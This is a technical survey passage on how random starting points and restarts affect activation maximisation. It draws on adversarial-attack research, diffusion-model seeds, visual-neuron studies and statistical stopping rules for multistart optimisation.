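This raised the average distance between outputs about 17-fold, to 6.41. Two steps of the ordinary attack raised it only to 0.43, so the increase depended on the random weights. In a separate test on ImageNet, a related method that computes the steps on a different network produced an average distance of 0.79, compared with 0.07 for Gaussian noise.

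Tashiro and colleagues then compared the two kinds of start over 20 restarts, with the same total number of steps for each. Output-diversified starts made the attack stronger, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 46.06 to 44.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5 to 42.3 per cent on ImageNet. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the method helps more when the network is more nonlinear, because distances between inputs then predict distances between outputs less well.

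On six published defences, going from one run to 20 uniform restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Switching those 20 restarts to output-diversified starts lowered it by another 0.8 to 17 points. For each defence, changing the starting distribution lowered accuracy more than adding 19 restarts did. The first diversified run was sometimes worse than an ordinary one because a random direction in the output may be useless, so the method needs several restarts to be worthwhile.

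Later work used the results of the first runs to choose better directions. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran output-diversified attacks with 50 restarts on 11 defended classifiers. The directions that led to successful attacks were unevenly distributed, with a different bias for each classifier. Liu and colleagues therefore chose random directions for the first restart, recorded which ones worked, and favoured similar directions afterwards.

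They tested this with five restarts on another set of 11 defended classifiers, which partly overlapped with the first. The learned directions lowered accuracy more than random ones did, by less than 0.4 points on eight classifiers and by up to 2.5 points on the other three. Reversed directions did worse than random ones on all 11. On one classifier, accuracy after the attack was 24.8 per cent with reversed directions, 10.0 with random ones and 7.8 with the learned ones, so a bad choice of start can evidently weaken the attack more than a good one strengthens it. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead varies the outputs through the direction of each step, without restarts.

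All of these experiments test attacks within a small distance of a real image. The equivalent in activation maximisation would be to spend the first few steps raising a random combination of units in a layer, then switch to the target unit. Standard Gaussian starts are much farther apart than starts around one image, so their outputs may already vary more. Checking this takes only one forward pass per start.

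Diffusion models are a more recent case where Gaussian starts give less variety than expected. These models generate an image by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt, and different starting noise often leads to nearly the same picture. Harrington and colleagues generated four images per prompt and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. For the SDXL-Turbo model, independent standard Gaussian starts scored 2.00 out of a possible 4.

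Multiplying each Fourier coefficient of white noise by f^(−α/2), with α = 0.2, and rescaling the result to variance 1 gives pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies. Starting from pink noise raised the score to 2.14 with no loss of image quality. For a second model, Flux.1 [schnell], the score rose from 2.01 to 2.21 with slightly lower quality. Optimising the four starts together to make the images differ as much as possible raised SDXL-Turbo's score to the maximum of 4. The optimisation mostly changed the lowest third of the frequencies.

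Li and colleagues kept the starts close to a standard Gaussian but moved them away from regions where the prompt most strongly influences the image. They argue that different starts in those regions tend to produce the same dominant kind of picture. In a two-dimensional toy problem with nine kinds of output, standard Gaussian starts produced five kinds and the adjusted starts produced all nine. On ImageNet classes, a single adjustment step raised the Vendi score from 4.27 to 4.69 and added about 3 per cent to the running time.

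These gains may not carry over to activation maximisation, because a diffusion model doesn't maximise a unit's activation. They do show that independent, nearly perpendicular starting points can still lead to near-duplicates.

### Uniform and learned starting rules

The best argument for choosing starts evenly is a worst-case result. Hu, Shonkwiler and Spruill (1994), in *Random Restarts in Global Optimization*, consider a search over a finite set of N possible starts. If each run has probability p of starting in the basin of the global optimum, the expected number of failed runs before the first success is (1 − p)/p.

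Suppose we know nothing about the function, so any one of the N points could be the whole basin. With uniform starts, p is at least 1/N, so the expected number of failures is at most N − 1. Any other distribution gives some point a probability below 1/N, and if that point is the basin, the expected number of failures exceeds N − 1. The uniform distribution is therefore minimax, meaning it has the smallest worst case. With four points, its worst case is three failures on average, compared with nine for a distribution with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

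The formal condition is that, for every point, the family of possible functions includes one whose only global optimum is at that point. The proof also requires that optimum's basin of attraction to contain only that point, which is a very pessimistic assumption for gradient ascent.

A standard Gaussian start rescaled to a fixed norm is uniformly distributed over the sphere, so in activation maximisation it is the natural counterpart of this rule. But the result shows only that uniform starts are the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about the function, not that they work well, and N − 1 failures is a very weak guarantee when N is large. What counts as uniform also depends on the coordinates, as the Fourier example shows.

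Ahuja, Dhurandhar and Varshney (2020), in *Learning to Initialize Gradient Descent Using Gradient Descent*, take the opposite approach and learn from problems they have already solved. They run gradient descent from random starts on many related problems and use the results to train one of two models:

- Val-Init predicts the final value that a start will reach. For a new problem it scores many random starts and runs only the most promising one.
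- Arg-Init predicts where a run will end and starts the search there.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that Val-Init does nearly as well as running all the candidate starts and keeping the best, provided that its prediction errors are small compared with the gaps between the optima. But in their experiments they compare it only with other single-start methods. They considered a comparison with several full runs unfair because those need more computation.

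For adversarial examples on MNIST, where a lower objective is better, the average objective was 3.41 with random starts, 1.66 with Arg-Init and 0.98 with Val-Init. On a data set of waveforms, Val-Init was only marginally better than random starts (−0.67 against −0.66), possibly because the local optima had similar values. On the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima, Val-Init did well but Arg-Init failed to find good starts.

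Learning also requires solved problems to train on, 1,500 of them for the Ackley function. Someone who wants to visualise thousands of units in one network might have enough runs to learn from, but would also need to give the model a numerical description of each unit. For a handful of units, it is simpler to use the computation for more random restarts.

### Recording the starts

A seed is the number that initialises a random number generator, and the same seed normally produces the same sequence of draws. Giving each restart its own seed makes it possible to repeat any one of them without rerunning those before it. The random shifts and rotations during a run need a seed too.

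A seed reproduces a starting point only when the distribution, coordinates, any rescaling and software version are also known. For example, *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimises randomly initialised images with an existing implementation of the method from *Feature Visualization*, so repeating its runs exactly would require that code. Saving the starting image itself is safer, and a 3 × 224 × 224 image takes up about 600 kilobytes at 32 bits per value.

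Even identical starting points can lead to different results on a graphics processor. Bladon and Bent found that runs with the same seed diverged when computed with 16-bit numbers, although the images for a face-selective brain region looked like faces each time.

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because 2049 can't be represented and rounds down to 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. The resulting changes in the gradient are small and usually matter little, but near the border between two basins they can send the run to a different optimum.

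Many libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of these operations, though it is often slower. Without this mode, running one saved start several times shows how much of the variation between restarts comes from the hardware.

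## What experiments find when one unit is optimised from many starts

Restarts can reach different activations, produce different images, or both. Most experiments with many starts measure variation in one more carefully than in the other, and the oldest experiments used networks far smaller than today's.

### Nine starts in small networks

The first test appears in the 2009 report that introduced activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network with three hidden layers on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For units in the second and third layers, they ran gradient ascent from nine uniform random starts and kept the result with the highest activation.

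Erhan and colleagues found that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The final activations were also similar, though they give no figures for them. The result surprised them because a third-layer unit is generally a highly non-convex function of its input. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units were more "unimodal" than expected, meaning that each had one dominant peak.

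When Erhan and colleagues moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, since the digit images had 784 and these patches only 400. They suggested that digits and very small patches are unusually simple data, and doubted that a single simple image could still represent a higher-layer unit once the training images got larger. Their nine-start result is therefore a poor guide to modern image classifiers, which train on far more varied images.

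### Distant inputs with similar values

A much larger test comes from research on adversarial attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) maximised a classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Each run started at a random point near a real image and had to keep every pixel within a set distance of its value in that image. This is activation maximisation with the loss as the unit.

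For each of five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, 100,000 searches started from uniform random points and ran until the loss levelled off. The final losses for an image were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained to resist attacks. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the region would be expected to be, and the angles between them were close to 90°.

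Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two maxima. The loss was highest at the two ends and clearly lower in the middle, though still far above the loss at a random point. This dip is weaker evidence of a valley than it seems, because the midpoint changes the image less than either end does. Where the two maxima push a pixel to opposite limits, the midpoint leaves that pixel unchanged. The loss might not dip along a curved path that kept the change at full size.

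Similar values across 100,000 starts also don't rule out a much better maximum with a tiny basin. If one start in a million led to it, 100,000 starts would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such isolated maxima may exist, but conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would find a significantly better maximum.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, found a similar combination with a different kind of search. Their method, XDream, is designed for real neurons, whose gradients nobody can compute. A generator turns a population of 20 latent codes into images, and a genetic algorithm breeds the next population from the codes whose images activated the unit most. They tested XDream on units in image classifiers instead of neurons, with a limit of 10,000 images per run.

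One study repeated the search for each unit from ten random starting populations. The final activation had a standard deviation of less than 10 per cent of its value. The final images differed pixel by pixel but had similar colours and shapes. Each run started from 20 codes, so starting from a single code would probably have produced a wider spread.

They also compared starting populations made from the 20 ImageNet images that activated a unit most, 20 from the middle of the ranking and the 20 that activated it least. *XDream* (2020), a later version of the study by Xiao and Kreiman, reports that the choice made no significant difference in an early layer. In the output layer, with the more effective of two ways to convert images into codes, starting from the best images instead of the worst raised the final activation by about 0.7 times the highest activation of any ImageNet image. Starts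 from the middle and worst images did about as well as random ones.

Runs from ten random starts can therefore agree closely yet all stop well below the highest activation the unit can reach. Xiao and Kreiman think the limited number of images per run is a more likely cause than local optima, because runs from bad starts improved on their first generation at least as much as other runs did.

### A case where restarts changed the verdict

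In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed protecting classifiers against attacks by training the network to give similar logits, or raw class scores, to an image and its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 1.5 to 27.9 per cent. They also proposed two variants that need less computation, clean logit pairing, which pairs unmodified images with each other, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

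Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested these defences with stronger versions of the same attack. Each run could change a pixel by up to 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. After searching for better settings, they replaced the default 40 steps of size 2.55 with 200 steps of size 50, then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starts. An image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails, so each image's result depends on the best run. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 MNIST images that each network still classified correctly.

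| Training method | One run, default settings | One run, better settings | 10,000 runs, better settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

Logit squeezing looks like a reasonable defence against one attack run with default settings, but it offers almost no protection against 10,000 runs with better settings. Among images on which a single run with the better settings failed, the extra starts succeeded on 87 per cent. For ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, they succeeded on only 5 per cent.

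Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all 10,000 runs for individual images. They marked the loss at which an attack is certain to succeed, −ln 0.1 or about 2.3. At that loss the correct class has a probability of 0.1, so with ten classes some other class must have a probability at least as high. For some images, only a small share of the starts reached that loss. Plots of the loss around an image also showed many local maxima in the networks with logit pairing or squeezing. The defences had made successful attacks harder to find but had not removed them.

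The number and size of the steps mattered at least as much as the restarts. On CIFAR-10, better settings reduced the accuracy of the network with logit squeezing from 27.0 to 7.0 per cent in a single run, and 100 restarts then reduced it to 1.7 per cent. For a network that Kannan and colleagues had released themselves, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 31.8, 10.0 and 3.6 per cent. Adding restarts to the default attack without changing its settings would have used much of the extra computation on poor runs.

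*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later reached a similar conclusion with far fewer starts. It used five restarts of an attack that adapts its step size, and found that methods of this type were not robust enough against strong attacks unless combined with adversarial training.

These results don't contradict the concentrated losses that Mądry and colleagues found, because the networks were different. They do show that concentration depends on the network and its training. Nobody can assume that a new network's losses will be concentrated without trying several starts, and a handful may be too few to show that they aren't.

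### Paths between separate optima

When two restarts end at different images, it is natural to picture two separate hilltops. They could also be two points on one long ridge. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths between different inputs that a classifier assigns to the same class with almost no loss. A barrier is a stretch of a path where the loss rises. Starting with two such inputs, A and C, they removed barriers as follows:

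1. Compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced points on the straight line from A to C. Call the point with the highest loss B.
2. Lower the loss at B by gradient descent for 1,024 steps, moving only at right angles to the line. Penalties discourage large changes and high-frequency patterns. Call the result B′.
3. Check the loss along the two straight segments from A to B′ and from B′ to C. If it still rises above 0.001 anywhere, repeat the procedure on that segment.

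A loss of 0.001 means the network gives the class a probability of 99.9 per cent. For pairs of real images from the same class, one correction was generally enough to keep the whole path below this limit. Paths between a real image and an adversarial example needed more corrections. The highest loss on the straight line between the two inputs averaged 5.82 for these pairs and 2.27 for pairs of real images, over 5,000 pairs of each kind.

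The most relevant test for activation maximisation used two images that Vrabel and colleagues had optimised from standard Gaussian noise for the class "golf ball". One looked partly like a golf ball, and the other contained only high-frequency patterns. A single correction was enough to connect them. For an untrained network with smaller inputs, two rounds of corrections produced a four-segment path between two optimised images. These tests covered only a few pairs, so we can't infer from them how often the procedure would fail.

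The corrections are also tiny. In the example with real images, B and B′ differ by at most 1 to 5 per cent of the largest pixel value and look almost identical. Vrabel and colleagues note that finding B′ resembles an adversarial attack. The images along a path can therefore look to a person like a meaningless blend of the two ends, even though the network assigns them to the class with near certainty.

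Their explanation comes from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a grid join up. In two dimensions, a cluster that spans the grid appears once about 59 per cent of the cells are filled. In higher dimensions every cell has more neighbours, so a much smaller share is enough.

To apply this to a network, they divide the space of inputs into cubes so small that the output barely changes within each one. They label each cube with the interval of width δ that contains its output. Two inputs with similar outputs are connected if a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label joins them. Suppose each cube has a given label with probability δ, independently of the others. In d dimensions a cube has 2d neighbours, so about 2dδ of them share its label. With δ = 0.001 and the 150,528 dimensions of a typical colour image, that is about 300 neighbours. The chance that a cube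 is cut off from the main cluster then falls exponentially with d.

Vrabel and colleagues call this a conjecture because nearby inputs produce similar outputs, so the labels are not independent. They expect this correlation to make connections easier. Their proof sketch covers only untrained networks in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. For trained networks, they speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs.

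High dimension alone doesn't guarantee a path between two peaks along which the activation stays high. In the fourth-power example with every λ equal to 1, the activation is the sum of the squared shares u_i. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the activation never exceeds the largest share. On any path from one pattern to another, two patterns must at some point tie for the largest share, with at most 0.5 each. The activation there is at most half its value at the ends, however many dimensions there are. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns typical inputs to random networks, but peaks are not typical inputs.

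The experiments also didn't connect maxima of an activation. With 1,000 classes, the loss is below 0.001 whenever the raw score of the class is at least about 13.8 higher than every other score, so margins of 15 and 60 both qualify. The score can therefore fall a long way between two maxima while the loss stays below 0.001.

Given the work on mode connectivity, a dip in activation along the straight line between two optima doesn't prove that they are separate, because a slightly bent path may avoid it. This applies to the results of Xiao and Kreiman, who blended pairs of optimised images in the generator's latent space. In the deeper layers, the midpoint activated the unit less than either end did, and they could not tell whether the strong images formed separate groups or one curved set. The procedure with B and B′ could help test this if, instead of lowering a loss, it raised the unit's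 activation at the point on the path where it is lowest. If activation then stayed close to that of both ends along the whole path, this would show that the two restarts had found parts of one ridge.

### Starting-point checks for visual neurons

A neuron's most exciting input is the image that a digital twin predicts will excite it most. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, generated these images for 150 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice, starting from Gaussian white noise. The shape of the final image was stable across different starts. They concluded that local maxima were not a problem for the search and that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances, which are changes to the image that leave the response high.

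This check measured how the images looked, and several choices made agreement more likely. The search averaged its gradient over four trained networks, filtered out high frequencies and blurred the image after every step, with less blur as the run went on. These constraints suppress the fine detail, where images from different starts differ most.

The results also depend on which neurons are selected. Walker and Sinz chose neurons with reliable responses that both the deep network and a much simpler model predicted well. The simpler model applies one fixed nonlinearity to a weighted sum of the pixels, so it has a single peak, like a first-layer unit. A neuron that it predicts well should be less likely to have several very different optima. But among these neurons, they preferred those for which the deep network most outperformed the simpler model, and those should be more likely to have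 several optima.

A successor study by Ding and colleagues, whose digital twin of the mouse visual cortex appeared earlier, qualifies the result. They generated 20 images per neuron, making them as different as possible while keeping each at 85 per cent or more of the highest predicted response. The 20 images were nearly identical for some of the 10,228 neurons and clearly different for others, with a continuous range in between. When they showed the images to the mice, the average response was 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting input.

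Restarts can agree even when many other images would excite the neuron almost as much. This can happen if the neuron's response has a long ridge with one slightly higher point, because gradient ascent will tend to end near that point from every start.

Results from the retina also give a reason to try more than one start. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* reports that the small change that would most increase a cell's response can point in different directions for different reference images. For a linear cell, the direction would be the same for every reference image, and all starts would lead to the same optimised image. For some retinal cells, a few such directions were not enough to describe the response.

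Recent studies generate these images on a scale that makes restarts require more computation. *MEIcoder* (2025) covers more than 7,000 neurons per data set, so ten restarts per neuron would need more than 70,000 runs. Testing restarts on a random sample of neurons would need far fewer. *MEIcoder* optimises from random images with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15, and uses the results to help a second network reconstruct what an animal saw, so a slightly worse optimum probably does little harm. Two studies from 2026 also start from noise. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* optimises a video for each nerve ending over 1,000 steps, and *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* optimises images for model neurons that imitate small volumes of the human brain.

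### Seeds in a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximisation to a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the layer's raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, using five seeds for each.

One autoencoder feature produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right for every seed and at every denoising time step tested. Another produced a human figure for different seeds at two of three time steps. The raw channels were less consistent. One produced butterfly-like shapes at an early time step, but at two others it produced noise that changed with the seed.

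That channel's activation peaked at 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal use, so the search had succeeded at raising activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the noise to channels that respond to several unrelated things, which the autoencoder separates into different features. They judged the images by eye because there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is.

For each of the five seeds, they first generated an image while artificially strengthening the target feature, then started the optimisation from that image, so the starts were not independent random draws. When they started from random noise instead, on six raw channels and six autoencoder features, every run ended in noise. Some of the agreement across seeds may therefore come from the starting images, which already contained traces of the feature.

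A pattern can also come from the starting point and be mistaken for something the unit responds to. In one test, a house-like shape appeared for a raw channel and seemed meaningful until the same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed. Optimising several units from one starting point is a simple way to catch this error, because a pattern that appears for all of them comes from the starting point.

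### When to expect a spread in activation or appearance

Final images can differ greatly even if the activation has only one peak. Suppose a first-layer unit computes h(x) = w·x, where w has length 1, and gradient ascent starts from standard Gaussian noise with 150,528 values. Without penalties or rescaling, every step adds a multiple of w and leaves the rest of the noise unchanged. After two runs have each moved their image a distance of 388, the length of a typical starting image, the final images have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, but their activations typically differ by less than 1 per cent. If the program rescales the image after each step, the leftover noise shrinks and all runs approach the same image.

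The results should therefore look different whenever the unit ignores part of the input and nothing in the objective removes the starting noise there. They are also likely to differ when the unit tolerates changes such as a shift in position, or responds to several unrelated things. They look more alike when smoothing is strong, the unit is nearly linear, or the starting images share content.

Final activations vary widely between runs when peaks of different heights all have sizeable basins. In the fourth-power example with one pattern at λ = 2 and ten at λ = 1, about 21 per cent of runs reach an activation of 2 and the rest stop at 1. The standard deviation is about a third of the mean, several times the spread that Xiao and Kreiman measured. A unit with one strongly preferred pattern and many weaker ones should behave like this. Mosbach and colleagues found that defences that roughen the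 loss surface can produce the same effect. Blocked gradients can also produce it.

Different runs reach similar activations when their peaks are shifted copies of one pattern, as with max-pooling. They may also do so when the activation at each peak is the sum of many small contributions. For example, if 100 independent contributions each vary by 30 per cent between runs, their sum varies by only 3 per cent. This could partly explain why Mądry and colleagues found such similar losses at maxima that were far apart, though they didn't test it.

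Runs can also end at nearly the same image with clearly different activations, most likely because some of them stopped too early.

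## How many restarts are needed

Let p be the single-run success probability, the chance that one restart ends at an optimum we would accept. Restarts are independent, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this probability at or below δ, we need

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

*Multistart with early termination of descents* (Žilinskas, Gillard and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for multistart, which is what the optimisation literature usually calls random restarts. The table gives the smallest whole number of restarts for four values of p.

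| p | Restarts for 95% confidence | Restarts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |

When p is small, n is about 3/p for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 per cent. The higher confidence level therefore takes only about 50 per cent more restarts, but small basins need many restarts at either level. Žilinskas and colleagues calculate that 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 restarts when p = 0.001.

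In the fourth-power example, where the best pattern was twice as strong as its rivals, p was about 0.61 with one rival, 0.21 with ten and 0.061 with a hundred. Finding the best pattern with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 4, 13 and 48 restarts respectively. If any of the patterns would do, one run is enough, so p depends on which patterns we accept as well as on the network.

The success probability p also differs between units, so using the average can give too few restarts for the hard ones. If half the units in a layer have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.05, the average is 0.475, and the formula gives five restarts. At least one of the five almost always succeeds on the easy units, but this happens for only 23 per cent of the hard ones.

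*Partial Reinitialisation for Optimisers* (2015) applies the same formula to a search that redraws only some of the variables. It notes that choosing a value for p means assuming something about the problem's structure. In a search with no structure to exploit, p can be so small that the number of redraws grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Estimating what the runs have missed

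Usually nobody knows p, and estimating it from pilot restarts can give too high a value. Suppose the estimate is the fraction of ten pilot restarts that come close to the best activation among them. The best run always counts as a success, so the estimate is at least 0.1, even if all ten runs missed a much higher peak.

A method from 1985 counts how often runs return to the same optimum. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, treat each run as a draw from a bag of coloured balls. Each colour is an optimum, and its share of the balls is the chance of starting in its basin. If 30 draws produce only three colours, the bag probably contains few others.

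We can't estimate the number of colours by maximum likelihood, because the estimate is infinite whatever the draws were. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore use Bayes' theorem. Before the first run, they treat every possible number of optima as equally likely, and for each number they treat every division of the starting space into basins as equally likely. After n runs that found w distinct optima, the expected total number of optima is

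w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)

and the expected share of the starting space that belongs to the basins already found is

(n − w − 1)(n + w) / (n(n − 1))

Their method uses uniform starts, but they note that any other starting distribution works too. For standard Gaussian starts, a basin's share is the probability that a draw lands in it.

If 10 runs find 3 distinct optima (n = 10, w = 3), the formulas give an estimated total of 5.4 optima and 87 per cent coverage. If 20 more runs find nothing new (n = 30, w = 3), the estimates become 3.5 optima and 99 per cent. The uncovered share, which simplifies to w(w + 1)/(n(n − 1)), is also the probability that the next run finds a new optimum. The 20 extra runs reduce it from 13 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

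Boender and Rinnooy Kan turn the first estimate into a stopping rule, under which the search ends when the expected total, rounded to a whole number, equals the number of optima found. Lagaris and Tsoulos (2008), in *Stopping rules for box-constrained stochastic global optimization*, restate this as stopping when the expected total exceeds the number found by no more than one half. A search that has found w optima therefore needs n ≥ 2w² + 3w + 2 runs. If every run ends at the same optimum, the rule requires 7 runs. Five are not enough, because the expected total is still two. The rule requires 16 runs for two optima, 29 for three and 232 for ten.

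Lagaris and Tsoulos tested this rule on 21 functions. On one with 400 local minima, it found all of them but used about 8 million function evaluations. A rule that stopped when the estimated uncovered share fell to 0.1 per cent found the same 400 with about 317,000 evaluations. On another function, with 100 minima, the rule based on the expected total stopped after finding only 12 on average, probably because most of that function's basins were much smaller than expected under the prior.

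### Runs that all end differently

The number of repeats, n − w, is the number of runs that ended at an optimum that an earlier run had already found. The coverage formula needs at least two repeats, and the formula for the expected total needs at least three. With ten runs and ten different results, the formulas give −45 optima and −22 per cent coverage. These numbers are meaningless because, without repeats, neither the data nor the prior puts an upper limit on the number of optima.

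In activation maximisation, two runs that climb the same peak rarely end with identical pixels, since they stop at slightly different points and may keep some of their starting noise. Estimates of coverage and of the total number of optima therefore depend heavily on how similar two images must be to count as the same optimum. Suppose a strict threshold sorts ten images into eight groups, a looser one into three and a very loose one into one. The coverage estimates are then 20, 87 and 98 per cent, and the strict threshold gives no finite estimate of the total number of optima.

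The threshold could apply to the two images' pixels or to the activations they produce in some layer of the network. Using layer activations groups images that the network processes similarly, even if their pixels differ. We could also group runs by the unit's final activation alone, which makes shifted copies of a pattern count as one optimum. This is sensible if we only want the highest activation, but it can also merge unrelated patterns that happen to activate the unit equally.

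A Good–Turing estimate avoids the breakdown. It puts the probability that the next run finds a new optimum at the number of optima that exactly one run found, divided by the number of runs, n. If ten runs find ten different optima, the estimate is 100 per cent, which is crude but reasonable. Unlike the Bayesian formulas, it also depends on how the runs are distributed among the optima. If ten runs split 8–1–1 between three optima, the estimate is 20 per cent; if they split 4–3–3, it is zero. The Bayesian estimate is 13 per cent in both cases.

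A new optimum may not be better than those already found, though. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (De Amorim, 2026) proves that run r beats all earlier runs with probability at most 1/r, whatever the distribution of results. This is because each of the r runs is equally likely to be the single best, and at most one can be. So even if ten runs ended at ten different images, the chance that the eleventh would reach a new highest activation, judged before any of the runs, was at most 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

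The expected number of times the record rises in n runs, counting the first, is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This bound is about 2.9 for ten runs and 5.2 for a hundred. After r runs, we need a total of more than 2.7r runs to expect one more improvement.

De Amorim proposes a rule for when to stop restarting k-means++, a clustering algorithm whose result also depends on a random start. The rule uses the Good–Turing estimate, a bound close to 1/r and a third bound based on statistical confidence, and stops the restarts when the smallest of the three falls below a chosen tolerance. On 34 real data sets, it balanced clustering quality against the number of restarts better than three older rules and several popular fixed counts.

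A search may have missed the best peak even when the next run is unlikely to improve on the results so far. If each run reaches that peak with probability p = 0.01, then 19 runs will all miss it 83 per cent of the time, although run 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of beating the first 19.

### Stopping when another run is not worth its price

Counting optima also leaves out how much better a new one would be. Betrò and Schoen (1987), in *Sequential stopping rules for the multistart algorithm in global optimisation*, instead model the values that the runs reach. In their follow-up, *Optimal and sub-optimal stopping rules for the Multistart algorithm in global optimization* (1992), they stop the search when the expected benefit of further runs is smaller than the penalty for making them. If each run has a penalty c, in the same units as the activation, the 1992 paper's criterion amounts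 to maximising the best activation minus nc, where n is the number of runs.

The simplest version compares c with the expected gain from just one more run, counting the gain as zero if that run fails to beat the current best. In the simulations for the 1992 paper, this one-step rule did surprisingly well for so little calculation.

Estimating the expected gain requires an assumption about unseen values. If we treated the observed activations as the full distribution, no future run could beat the best one, and the expected gain would always be zero. Betrò and Schoen solve this with a Bayesian model that doesn't fix the shape of the distribution in advance.

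The gain from another run can also be estimated roughly without a model. Suppose the best of n runs reached 8.4 and the second best 8.0. Each run was equally likely to come last, so with probability 1/n the last run was the best one and raised the record by 0.4. Otherwise it added nothing. The average gain from the last run was therefore 0.4/n, or 0.04 for ten runs, and the expected gain from the next run is no larger than the expected gain from the last. If a run is worth doing only for a gain of 0.05 or more, this is a good time to stop. The estimate is noisy, and it is zero whenever two runs tie for the best.

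A normal distribution illustrates how quickly the gains shrink. The expected maximum of n independent normal draws lies above the mean by the following amounts:

| Runs | Expected maximum above the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Going from five runs to ten adds about 0.075 standard deviations per run, and going from ten to thirty adds about 0.025 per run. If a run is worth doing only when it adds at least 0.05 standard deviations on average, the right number to plan is ten, because the tenth run adds 0.054 and the eleventh adds 0.048.

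Xiao and Kreiman found that final activations varied by less than 10 per cent between searches. If the standard deviation were 10 per cent and the activations were normally distributed, the best of five runs would be about 12 per cent above the average run, and the best of thirty about 20 per cent above it. That difference may not matter to someone who only wants to see what a unit responds to.

Real activations need not be normally distributed. A normal distribution has no upper limit, but a unit's activation does if the input has a fixed norm. The results may also fall into separate clusters. In the fourth-power example with ten rivals, every run ends at either 1 or 2, so the best value stays at 1 until a run reaches 2, and more restarts cannot raise it further. A pilot of ten runs would miss a rare peak far above the others, and no curve fitted to those runs would predict it.

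Some earlier restart strategies assumed that results follow an extreme-value distribution, the kind that describes the maximum of many random numbers. György and Kocsis (2014) explain in *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* that this assumption was made because a local search itself picks the best of many candidates. An extreme-value distribution may be a better model than a normal distribution, but it is still an assumption about values beyond the observed range.

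On large problems, the gains from restarting can almost disappear. *Iterated Local Search* describes how the results of local searches on large, generic problems cluster more tightly around their mean as the problems grow. Much better solutions exist, but random restarts become less likely to find them. The concentrated losses that Mądry and colleagues measured from 100,000 starts look similar. A small spread between runs is therefore a good reason to stop restarting, even if better optima exist.

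### More restarts or longer runs

With a fixed budget, more restarts mean fewer steps for each. Let p(T) be the chance that a run of T steps succeeds. Five runs of 100 steps beat one run of 500 if

1 − (1 − p(100))⁵ > p(500)

For example, if p(100) = 0.1 and p(500) = 0.3, at least one of five short runs succeeds 41 per cent of the time, and one long run succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If p(100) is only 0.02, the figure for the short runs falls to 10 per cent, and the long run is much better. The formula assumes that success depends only on T, so a researcher would need to measure p(T) with the optimiser and step size they plan to use.

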